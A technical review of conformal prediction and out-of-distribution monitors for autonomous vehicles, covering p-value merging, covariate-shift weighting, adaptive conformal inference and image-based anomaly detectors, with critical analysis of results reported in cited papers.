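In the feedback loop, the monitor records a vote for each frame and discards the p-values behind it. In *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2022) kept the p-values instead. For each label, they merged the p-values from the last K frames into one and built the prediction set from the merged values.

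The difficulty is that consecutive frames do not supply independent evidence. The table applies several merging rules to two sets of three p-values for the label "stop":

| Rule | Merged value of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 | Merged value of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 | Valid for dependent frames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.28 | 0.20 | Yes |
| e × geometric mean (e ≈ 2.718) | 0.23 | 0.27 | Yes |
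| K × minimum (Bonferroni) | 0.06 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 − (1 − minimum)^K | 0.06 | 0.27 | Nearly |
| Fisher's method, from the product | 0.02 | 0.03 | No |
| Stouffer's method, from normal scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

Fisher's method computes how often the product of K independent p-values would be as small as the one observed. Three identical frames, each with a p-value of 0.10, contain no more evidence than one, but Fisher's method treats them as independent and combines them into a p-value of 0.03. At ε = 0.05, the monitor would then exclude "stop".

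Two of the safe rules have short proofs. The maximum p-value is at most ε only if every frame's p-value is at most ε, which is no more likely than any single frame's p-value being at most ε. K times the minimum is at most ε only if at least one frame's p-value is at most ε/K. Each of the K frames has at most an ε/K chance of this, so the total chance is at most ε.

The plain average of p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose that whenever the first of two p-values is below 0.1, the second equals 0.1 minus the first, and otherwise the two are equal. Each is still spread evenly between zero and one, but their average is 0.05 or less in 10% of cases instead of 5%. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, cite an older proof that doubling the average always gives a valid p-value and that no smaller factor does so in general. They credit the factor e for the geometric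 mean to another statistician and extend the results to a family of averages. All these rules require each frame's p-value to be valid.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos also tried merging p-values by rank. They merged the true label's p-values in a separate group of calibration sequences, using a simple rule such as the minimum or the sum, and then ranked each new merged value among the values from those sequences. This is conformal prediction again, with a window of frames as the example instead of one image, and it accounts for dependence within a window.

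They tested the rules on images of 30 × 30 pixels with a siamese network and the nearest-centroid score. The network's accuracy was 95.5% on shuffled images and 92.3% on unseen sequences. To measure calibration, they averaged the gap between ε and the actual error rate over 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.2. With single frames from sequences, the gap was 4.2 percentage points. After merging, the gaps in percentage points were:

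| Rule | 2 frames | 5 frames | 9 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| e × geometric mean | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| K × minimum, as reported | 9.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| 1 − (1 − minimum)^K | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Fisher | 8.6 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Stouffer | 12.6 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Rank of the minimum | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rank of the sum | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

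As expected, Fisher's and Stouffer's methods got worse as the window grew. The maximum became too cautious, which also counts as miscalibration under this measure.

The reported figures for K times the minimum cannot be right. K × minimum is never smaller than 1 − (1 − minimum)^K, so it keeps at least as many labels and misses the true one no more often. A rule that is only too cautious can have a gap of at most about 10 points, the average value of ε in the test, but the table gives 21.6. The experiment probably used the minimum without multiplying it by K.

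The good result for twice the mean also calls for caution. If single frames had valid and nearly identical p-values, doubling them would cut the error rate to about half of ε, leaving a gap of about 5 points. The measured gap was as low as 0.6 points, so the doubling seems to have offset the single frames' excess errors. That excess could be larger or smaller on another road, so the result may not carry over.

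Ranking is better justified because it learns from whole sequences. But the comparison starts at two frames, so it doesn't separate the benefit of merging from the benefit of calibrating on separate sequences. The benchmark has 1,728 physical signs, and the ranking could use at most about 310 of them, which is too few to support an error rate of one in a thousand.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos then used the merged p-values to decide which outputs to accept. Their monitor computes a weighted sum of the credibility, here the largest merged p-value, and what they call the confidence, which is one minus the second-largest. It accepts the top label if this sum exceeds a threshold. They chose the weights to minimize the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all possible thresholds. This average fell from 1.1% with single frames to 0.7% with two and 0.3% with nine, whichever simple merging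 rule they used.

The measure deals directly with errors among accepted outputs, which the conformal bound does not cover, but it has no proven limit on them either. Part of the gain may come from timing, because a nine-frame window is full only at the ninth frame, when the sign is already larger in the image. Boursinos and Koutsoukos do not say how they scored the earlier frames.

Boursinos's dissertation, *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning Enabled Components*, brings together the feedback loop, the merged p-values and the Venn predictors, and concludes that all its approaches can form well-calibrated monitors. For the feedback loop, this goes further than the original paper, which states that the error rate on sequences has no bound.

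### Reweighting the calibration set for new conditions

Merging frames does not help when every frame comes from conditions that the calibration set represents poorly. The monitor in the earlier example, with ε = 0.05, fails on 1% of daytime images and 41% of night images. When one image in ten is taken at night, its overall error rate is 5%. If winter raises the share of night images to one half, the error rate rises to 21%, even though neither the network nor the monitor has changed.

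Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration example a weight w(x), which is how common inputs like x are in the new conditions divided by how common they were in the old ones. The p-value becomes

p(y) = (total weight of calibration examples with scores ≥ α(x, y), plus w(x)) / (total weight of all calibration examples, plus w(x))

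When all weights are 1, this is the ordinary formula. In the winter example, each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daytime image a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Night images then make up half of the total weight, matching their share of images on the road, and the average error rate returns to at most 5%. The monitor may still fail more often at night than by day.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time. When the researchers resampled the test data to favor certain inputs, the figure fell to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

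The correction makes the result depend on fewer examples. A common estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 calibration images in the winter example, this gives 360. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes weighting as the standard tool for this problem and includes a more extreme case. One small group of inputs has a weight of about 21, and all others have about 0.99, as would happen if a rare condition went from one input in 2,100 to one in 100. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although 99% of the inputs have hardly changed.

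To use this method, a car must know how much more or less likely each image is under the new conditions than under the old ones, or estimate this accurately from a large number of unlabeled images. By the time it has collected those images, it has already been driving in the new conditions. The calibration set must also contain examples of every new condition. If it has no night images, no finite weight can make up for their absence.

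The method also assumes that p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a related set of weights for label shift, in which labels become more or less common but examples of each label look the same. These weights could suit a car that moves from city streets to a motorway and meets familiar signs in different proportions. A Chinese sign shown to a classifier built for European signs fits neither case, because the correct label is missing from the classifier's list of labels.

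### Changing ε after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, took a different approach that requires no knowledge of the new conditions. Their method adjusts the working error rate after every prediction. With ε as the target rate and ε_t as the rate in use at step t, the update is

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. A miss lowers ε_t, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it slightly. With a target of 0.1, one miss offsets nine correct sets, so ε_t has no net change when one set in ten is wrong.

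The next table uses the 19 calibration scores from the sign reader with three labels, a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.05:

| Step | ε_t | Labels the monitor excludes | Outcome | Next value of ε_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | Those with scores above 0.71 | Correct | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | Those with scores above 0.71 | Missed | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | Those with scores above 0.88 | Missed | 0.015 |
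| 4 | 0.015 | None | Correct | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | None | Correct | 0.025 |

After two misses, the monitor returns all three labels for every image and continues to do so for another five steps, until ε_t reaches 0.05. These outputs always include the correct label but give the planner no useful information. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller γ of 0.005, which makes the monitor steadier but slower to respond.

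The proof makes no assumption about the data. If ε_t falls below zero, the set contains every label, so the next outcome is correct and ε_t rises. If ε_t goes above one, the set is empty, so the next outcome is a miss and ε_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that γ times the number of excess errors equals the total fall in ε_t, which gives

error rate over T steps ≤ ε + (ε₁ + γ) / (γT)

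With ε and ε₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, the last term is 21/T, so the monitor can never make more than 21 errors beyond the target of one in ten. At ten images a second, the error rate can be at most 13.5% over a minute of driving and at most 10.06% over an hour.

This result limits only the average error rate over the stream of data. A monitor could satisfy it by returning every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one for this reason.

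The errors can also cluster at the worst moment. From ε_t = 0.1, the monitor could miss about 22 times in a row before its sets included every label, which is over two seconds at ten images a second. An easy stretch of road makes this worse, because ε_t keeps rising while the monitor makes fewer errors than the target allows. From ε_t = 0.5, the monitor could miss about 111 times in a row, or for 11 seconds, before its sets included every label.

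Strict targets also make the monitor slow to recover from a miss. With a target of one error in a thousand and γ still at 0.005, a single miss would push ε_t from 0.001 to about −0.004, and each correct step would raise it by only 0.000005. The monitor would return every label for about 800 steps, or 80 seconds.

The hardest requirement for a car is err_t, because the monitor has to check afterwards whether its set contained the true value. Gibbs and Candès demonstrated the method on stock price volatility, which anyone can look up the next day. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which a fixed ε clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to its 90% coverage target on all 12.

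After a car classifies a road sign, it doesn't receive the true label. It could treat its own predictions as true labels, much as the adaptive method in Boursinos's dissertation labels new inputs itself. But a confident wrong prediction would then count as correct, and ε_t would rise when it should fall.

### Predicting collisions of a model car and a race car

Predictions about movement avoid the labeling problem because the car can check them later by observing where things went. Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* to build a monitor that predicts whether the vehicle will come too close to an obstacle within the next five time steps.

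They chose to predict danger directly because an unfamiliar input does not always cause a failure. In a preliminary experiment, a small network balanced a pole on a simulated cart while they varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the movements differed greatly from those in training, but the pole stayed up. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar input would have raised many false alarms.

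At each step, a network takes the vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings and predicts the next five. The monitor finds the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required safety distance. If the car is predicted to come within 0.5 meters of a wall and must stay 0.3 meters away, the predicted clearance is 0.2 meters. Five steps later, the monitor compares this prediction with what happened. Adaptive conformal prediction turns the recent errors into a margin, with a target of 10% and γ = 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted clearance is smaller than the margin.

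The monitor also retrains by saving the cases with large prediction errors, grouping similar ones and training an extra network on each group. While the vehicle drives, the monitor picks the network whose training data best match the current movement. Lin and colleagues expected that without retraining, adaptive conformal prediction would be too cautious in new conditions and cause more false alarms.

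They tested the monitor in two simulations. In the first, an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale model, drove around a square hallway 1.5 meters wide, steered by a network that received 21 lidar distances. They made the conditions unfamiliar by removing three or five of the lidar readings or by adding noise. In the second, a race car drove on a two-lane track with other vehicles. Its steering network was trained with one other vehicle and tested with up to five.

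The baselines were the prediction without any margin, ordinary conformal prediction with a fixed margin, and robust conformal prediction. The robust method widens the margin to cover every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The table gives averages over ten trials for the harshest conditions. Recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were right:

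| Method | Recall, 5 readings missing | Recall, strongest noise | Recall, up to 5 vehicles | Precision, 5 readings missing | Precision, strongest noise | Precision, up to 5 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48% | 79% | 82% | 100% | 97% | 71% |
| Conformal | 56% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 79% | 67% |
| Robust conformal | 45% | 63% | 77% | 87% | 87% | 71% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 96% | 97% | 92% | 61% | 54% |
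| Adaptive conformal with retraining | 94% | 98% | 98% | 76% | 79% | 59% |

The full monitor caught at least 94% of the violations in each of these settings and warned of them an average of 4.75 to 4.93 steps ahead, out of a maximum of five. But it also raised false alarms, which made up about four in ten of its alarms on the race track.

With five lidar readings missing, the adaptive method kept its average error rate within the theoretical limits but predicted only 56% of the violations, no more than ordinary conformal prediction did. The guarantee can mean little for safety because every step counts equally toward the average error rate, and most steps are far from a collision. Lin and colleagues note sudden drops in safety at places that are hard to drive through, such as sharp corners. Retraining provided almost all of the improvement in this setting.

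They also prove that if the monitor never raises an alarm, the vehicle keeps its safety distance in at least 90% of steps on average, minus a term that shrinks over time. Breaking the safety distance in one step out of ten would be unacceptable on a public road.

As expected, the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction no longer held. Its margin was large enough 92% of the time for the F1Tenth car in familiar conditions, but only 72% of the time with the strongest noise. For the race car, the figure fell from 83% with one other vehicle to 64% with up to five.

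Robust conformal prediction gave a large enough margin only 41% of the time for the F1Tenth car in familiar conditions. Lin and colleagues explain that the shift exceeded what the method permits, since they had allowed for a distance of 0.08 but estimated 0.14 even in familiar conditions. But a robust margin should be at least as wide as an ordinary one from the same calibration scores, so it should not fail more often. The robust baseline may have used different scores or contained an error, which makes the adaptive method's lead over it weak evidence.

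Both simulations gave the monitor exact data on the map, the vehicle's own state and the position of every obstacle. Lin and colleagues did this to separate predicting danger from detecting objects. In a real car, cameras and other sensors would have to supply those positions. If they missed a pedestrian, the monitor would predict a clear road, and its later check of that prediction would find no error. Retraining also requires examples of large errors in the new conditions, including crashes, which are easy to collect in a simulator but must be avoided on the road.

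*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) addresses some of these weaknesses. It argues that a monitor has to control how severe violations are as well as how often they occur. Its update weights each miss by its cost, so the prediction sets grow quickly after a dangerous error and stay smaller in normal operation. This could make a near-collision count more than a harmless error on an empty road, as long as someone can assign the costs sensibly.

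Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tries to prepare for the new conditions. The method generates artificial data with a diffusion model, a type of neural network, and uses robust conformal prediction to allow for differences between the artificial and real data. Rahaman tested it in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents. How well it works on a road depends on whether the allowance is large enough, and the estimates by Lin and colleagues show that even conditions that seem familiar can exceed such a limit.

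*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the update of Gibbs and Candès to safety filters, which override a controller's command when it appears dangerous. Here the update also needs the true outcome to arrive after a delay, for example at the next time step. A system that reads road signs never receives the true outcome, so a monitor for camera images has to look for changes in the images, as martingale tests on successive frames do.

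## Alarms for unfamiliar camera frames (2020 to 2026)

The traffic-sign monitors could test each of 43 labels because a cropped image shows one sign from a known list. A full camera frame can show any combination of objects, such as two parked cars, a cyclist and a half-hidden traffic light, so a monitor cannot compute a p-value for every possible description of the scene. The first monitors for whole frames used no labels, though researchers later put conformal bounds on single detected objects and on steering angles.

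A hazard may also occupy very little of the frame. In an image of 2048 × 1024 pixels, an obstacle of 30 × 30 pixels, such as a tire in the lane, covers 0.04% of the area. Suppose a monitor scores each frame by its average error per pixel, which varies between 0.010 and 0.012 on ordinary frames. If the obstacle raises the error of its own pixels by 1, the frame's average rises by only 0.0004, so the score can stay within its ordinary range.

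The number of frames makes false alarms hard to avoid. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 108 false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one every 1,000 hours, a monitor could flag at most one ordinary frame in 108 million. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration frames, so a monitor that judged each frame by itself would need about 108 million of them before any p-value could be low enough to trigger an alarm. Recording them would take 1,000 hours of driving, and even that would be too little because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A practical monitor therefore has to combine evidence from several frames.

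### Testing for familiarity instead of labels

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) introduced the Vanderbilt laboratory's first monitor for unfamiliar frames. The monitor tests whether a frame resembles the training data and does not use the driving network's output. It uses conformal anomaly detection, which assigns each frame a nonconformity score and a p-value. A frame with a p-value below ε is marked as an anomaly.

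If the frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε, for the same reason that a conformal prediction set rarely excludes the true label. The proof does not guarantee a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar frames. That rate depends entirely on the score, and even random scores would satisfy the false-alarm bound.

Storing all the training images and searching them for neighbors was impractical at this size, so Cai and Koutsoukos trained networks to compute the score. The first was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image, then rebuilds it. Its encoder turns the frame into a probability distribution over lists of 1,024 numbers. The monitor draws N lists from this distribution, and the decoder turns each one back into an image. Each rebuilt image's score is its squared difference from the original frame. The network was trained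 only on familiar scenes, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

The second network, deep support vector data description (SVDD), has no decoder. Training pushes its outputs for all training images toward one fixed point c, and the score of a new frame is the squared distance between the network's output and c. A network could achieve this by giving the same output for every image, so the designers leave out the constant terms normally added at each layer and avoid activation functions with an upper or lower limit. SVDD gives only one score per frame, so the monitor collects the scores of the last N frames.

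### Adding up small p-values

The monitor combines its N p-values with a martingale, which works like the capital of a gambler who bets that the p-values will be small. For a chosen b between 0 and 1, each p-value multiplies the capital by b · p^(b−1). With b = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the capital does not grow on average.

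Cai and Koutsoukos average the result over all bet sizes, so that nobody has to choose b:

M = ∫₀¹ [b · p₁^(b−1)] × … × [b · p_N^(b−1)] db

The SVDD monitor raises an alarm as soon as log M, the natural logarithm of M, exceeds a threshold τ. Ten p-values of 0.05 give a log M of about 7.7, and ten of 0.01 give about 19, so with τ = 12 the monitor would raise an alarm only in the second case.

The VAE monitor also applies a step called CUSUM (cumulative sum). For each frame, it adds log M minus a constant δ to a running total S, and it resets S to zero whenever the total would turn negative. It raises an alarm when S exceeds τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, a frame with a log M of 30 adds 24 to S, so it takes seven such frames, rather than one, to trigger an alarm.

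If the p-values were independent and evenly spread, the chance that M reaches C or more would be at most 1/C. For τ = 12, that is about one window in 163,000. But consecutive frames of a street are nearly identical, so their p-values are too. In the extreme case of ten identical p-values, any value below about 0.026 would raise an alarm, which would happen in about one window in 38. Only testing can show where the real false alarm rate lies between these limits.

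Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this problem for SVDD. They propose using a short window, in which consecutive frames should differ mainly by random noise and so could count as exchangeable. This does not solve the problem, because the proof requires the new frames to be exchangeable with the calibration frames as well as with each other.

For the VAE, they treat the N p-values as independent, which is also doubtful because all N rebuilt images come from one frame. If the frame is ordinary but hard to rebuild, all N p-values will be small, and the martingale will count the same evidence N times. The settings they found by search fit this explanation, since they had to raise δ from 5 to between 16 and 18 as N rose from 5 to 20.

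Like Boursinos and Koutsoukos, they leave out the added 1 in the p-value, so a single frame that looks stranger than every calibration image makes the martingale infinite. Their program probably used a minimum value, because otherwise their tests should have produced more false alarms.

### Braking in the rain and steering past painted lines

The first test used an emergency braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and another chose how hard to brake. The car started about 100 meters away at 90 to 100 km/h, and the camera took 20 frames a second. Cai and Koutsoukos trained both monitors on the 8,160 images used for the distance network and calibrated them on 2,040 more. All these images had light rain, between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100.

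The rain gradually increased in the 200 test episodes and exceeded 20 in 92 of them. It changed only the images and did not affect the road's grip. In one such episode, the distance error grew to almost 11 meters, compared with an average of 0.56 meters in ordinary tests, and the car hit the one in front.

The table lists the setting with the fewest false alarms for each value of N. The delay starts when the rain exceeds 20.

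| Monitor | False alarms in 108 ordinary episodes | Missed among 92 rainy episodes | Average delay | Median run time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, N = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
| VAE, N = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| VAE, N = 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD, N = 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

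SVDD was faster to compute and, with a longer window, faster to react. The VAE with 20 samples needed 75 ms when a new frame arrived every 50 ms, which contradicts the paper's description of all run times as much smaller than the time between frames. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, only 33 ms would be available, so the VAE with 10 samples would be too slow as well. Part of the reaction delay is unavoidable because the rain had only just passed the limit, but a car at 100 km/h travels 18 meters in 0.66 seconds.

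The false alarm counts come from too little driving to establish a low false alarm rate. The example episodes lasted about seven seconds, so 108 episodes of that length come to roughly 13 minutes of ordinary driving. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose δ and τ by a search and do not mention using separate episodes for it. If they used the same episodes, the counts would be optimistic.

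One of the less strict settings, SVDD with N = 20 and τ = 16, shows the effect of dependent frames. It raised one false alarm in 13 minutes, but if the p-values had been independent, the chance of any false alarm in that time would have been at most about 0.2%.

The second test used CARLA's own steering network, which turns camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. An attacker had painted black lines on the road to make the car leave its path in a right-hand bend. The monitors flagged all 105 attacks, but only 69 of them made the car crash, so it is unclear whether an unfamiliar frame is also a dangerous one. Cai and Koutsoukos report no false alarms or delays for this test, and they calibrated the monitors on only 127 images.

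### Errors that matter and errors that don't

In one ordinary episode of the braking test, the VAE monitor's martingale rose because the decoder reconstructed a roadside speed-limit sign badly, although the sign had no bearing on the distance to the car in front. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes this as a general weakness of VAEs. They have trouble reproducing fine details, many of which don't affect the driving network's output.

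He multiplies the error at each pixel by a saliency map, which estimates how much that pixel influenced the driving network. A badly rebuilt brake light then counts for much more than a badly rebuilt roadside sign. But the map comes from the same network the monitor is meant to check, so if an obstacle doesn't affect that network's output, the monitor will discount it too.

Koutsoukos also reports a test of a monitor that combined a VAE with SVDD, using airport images from Boeing. The monitor was trained on 23,403 images of airplanes and ground vehicles, and images of people served as the unknown class. On 3,249 known and 1,135 unknown test images, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen image of a person scored higher than a randomly chosen known image about 85% of the time. That separation is weak for a monitor that must almost never raise a false alarm.

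Another fix was to give the monitor the driving network's output along with the frame. The monitor should then detect when the two don't match, as when a clear image of a car 20 meters ahead comes with an estimate of 60 meters. A monitor that receives only the image cannot detect this, and the image and the estimate may each be familiar on their own. Vanderbilt University's project page lists two such monitors by Cai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, both built on a VAE that also predicts the distance. The 2020 version detected images that an attacker had altered. In the emergency braking simulation, the 2021 version detected several kinds of shift with few false alarms and ran fast enough to check each frame before the next arrived.

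None of these monitors identifies what makes a frame unfamiliar, although a car might respond differently to heavy rain than to darkness. Ramakrishna and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a β-VAE, which is trained with extra weight, β, on keeping the numbers in the compressed image independent of one another. Ideally, one number then changes mostly with rain and another mostly with brightness. The monitor tracks the numbers that respond to such features, and the one that leaves its usual range indicates the likely cause.

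A single β-VAE replaces the older method of identifying causes, a chain of separate detectors that needs more computing power than a small onboard computer can spare. According to Vanderbilt University, the researchers demonstrated it in the CARLA simulator and on nuImages, a set of real driving photographs. The β-VAE only partly separates image features into different numbers, so an unfamiliar condition that affects several numbers at once may still be hard to identify.

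### Scores from transformed images

Reconstruction measures familiarity indirectly, because the network must learn to reproduce every detail of an image. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the effect of simple transformations. A network trained on tilted and shifted versions of its images should give the same answer before and after a tilt. It has learned to do this only for familiar images, so its answer may change when an unfamiliar image is tilted.

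Suppose a classifier gives a familiar image probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and after a small rotation 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05. The score, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.0008. An unfamiliar image might start with the same probabilities but change to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 after the rotation, which gives a score of 0.915. The network was 90% confident about both images before the rotation, so its softmax confidence would not have distinguished them.

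A single transformation may leave an unfamiliar image looking normal by chance. iDECODe therefore applies several random transformations, adds up their scores and ranks the total against the totals of calibration images, each with its own random transformations. The scores for an image can depend on each other because the method ranks only their total. The probability of a false alarm on an ordinary image is at most ε if the image and the calibration images are independent draws from one distribution.

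The measure of change also matters. Kaur and colleagues got relatively poor results with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They suggest that a network may give all classes nearly equal probabilities for an unfamiliar image, both before and after the image is transformed, so the divergence stays small. iDECODe did better than earlier detectors on image and audio collections, but it was not tested on driving. Developers would need to choose transformations carefully for road use, since mirroring an image turns a left-turn sign into a right-turn sign.

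### A frozen camera and a skidding car

A stuck camera can send the same picture of an open road over and over. Every frame is familiar, so a monitor that scores frames one at a time has no basis for raising an alarm, even if it then adds up the scores. A skid poses a similar problem because it shows only in how the view changes between frames. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, call such sequences temporal out-of-distribution inputs. On simulated frozen-camera clips, both the VAE monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos and the β-VAE monitor performed poorly.

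In 2021, Feng, Easwaran and a colleague published a detector that measures optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames. It can detect some temporal shifts, such as a frozen picture, which has no flow. Kaur and colleagues point out that it has no bound on false alarms and works only for video.

CODiT applies the idea behind iDECODe to short clips. It plays a clip at double speed, backward or with its frames shuffled, and a network predicts which change it made. The network learns to do this well on ordinary driving clips, and its error is the nonconformity score. If the camera is frozen, the shuffled clip is identical to the original, so the network has no way to identify the change and its error should be large.

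For each clip, CODiT samples several transformations, computes a p-value for each, and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. In CARLA driving scenes, it outperformed the single-frame monitors on bad weather and darkness, and the optical-flow detector on temporal shifts. It also worked on recordings of people walking, where the ordinary data came from healthy people and the unfamiliar data came from patients with Parkinson's and similar diseases.

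CODiT's claimed bound on false alarms requires the merged p-values to be independent. CODiT draws its transformations independently but applies them all to the same clip, so an ordinary clip that the network handles poorly could produce several small p-values at once. Fisher's method would then exaggerate the evidence, as it does with neighboring frames of a traffic sign. Engineers could avoid this by ranking the merged value against merged values from calibration clips, as iDECODe does with its totals. Even a valid bound would apply only to individual clips. Overlapping clips from the same drive are not independent, so false alarms would still cluster.

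### Embeddings from large pretrained models

Cai and Koutsoukos trained their monitors on 8,160 images for the braking test and only 506 for the steering test. Large vision models learn from millions of varied images, and their embeddings separate many objects and conditions that a small network was never trained to tell apart. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such embeddings improve monitoring.

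They compared four families of models. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from unlabeled images, and Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in text. The monitor uses only the part of each model that processes images. It turns a whole frame into one embedding, usually of 512 to 1,536 numbers, without access to the driving network.

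A second component learns which embeddings are common in ordinary driving. The simplest version compares a new embedding with the average of all training embeddings. A Gaussian mixture model describes the common embeddings as several overlapping clusters. The most flexible option is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map from the embeddings to a standard bell-shaped distribution. This map yields a probability density for any new frame, and a low density means the frame is unfamiliar.

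Most tests used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities, as the ordinary data. For the real weather conditions, clear-weather images from another collection, ACDC, took its place. Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of ordinary test frames and then counted how many unfamiliar frames it also accepted. The table gives these missed shares for the best version of each of three model families, all with a normalizing flow:

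| Unfamiliar frames | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on German roads (Lost and Found) | 16% | 37% | 46% |
| Artificial objects added to Cityscapes images | 2% | 43% | 69% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
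| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Indian roads | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Keser and colleagues also trained small, ordinary autoencoders on Cityscapes and used their embeddings in the same way. These did much worse, missing between 56% and 94% of the Lost and Found images, depending on the settings. This comparison does not directly test the monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos, which scores the reconstruction error instead of the embedding. Methods that used the driving network's own outputs or internal values also did worse, missing between 43% and 97% of these images.

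Pretraining helped most with strange objects. A model with the same design as the best one, Grounding DINO, but trained only on ImageNet photographs, missed 5% of the frames with artificial raindrops but 53% of those with added objects. Grounding DINO missed 2% of the frames with added objects. These embeddings therefore reduce the older problem of small hazards being lost in a summary of the scene, though one in six real obstacle scenes still passed as normal.

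Real rain was harder to detect than artificial rain because the real images mostly show wet roads, while the artificial ones have drops on the lens that distort the whole picture. A wet road can matter more for driving than a drop on the lens, since it lengthens braking distances.

Several features of the test make the monitors look better than they are. Keser and colleagues tested 19 versions of the models in combination with five ways to describe the embeddings, so the best combination ranked first partly by luck. The choice of description made a large difference on the artificial objects, where Grounding DINO missed 2% with a normalizing flow, 58% with a Gaussian mixture and 82% with the average embedding. An engineer who doesn't know which hazards a car will meet can't use results on those hazards to choose a combination.

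Many of the unfamiliar frames also come from a different dataset than the ordinary ones. A monitor could score perfectly on Indian roads by reacting to the camera, the light or the color of the buildings rather than to anything that affects driving. The Lost and Found images are a fairer test because their designers recorded them in conditions close to those of Cityscapes, but the places and streets may still differ slightly.

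### What a 5% false alarm rate means on the road

The threshold in these tests rejects 5% of ordinary frames. At 30 frames a second, that is 5,400 false alarms an hour. A threshold that rejects fewer frames would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards, and Keser and colleagues don't report how many more. The Cityscapes validation set, which supplied most of the ordinary test frames, has only 500 images, too few to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%, let alone one in 108 million frames.

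A better embedding can provide the score for conformal anomaly detection, which would bound the false alarm rate per frame. But consecutive frames still have nearly identical embeddings, so a martingale built on them would overcount evidence, as it does with SVDD.

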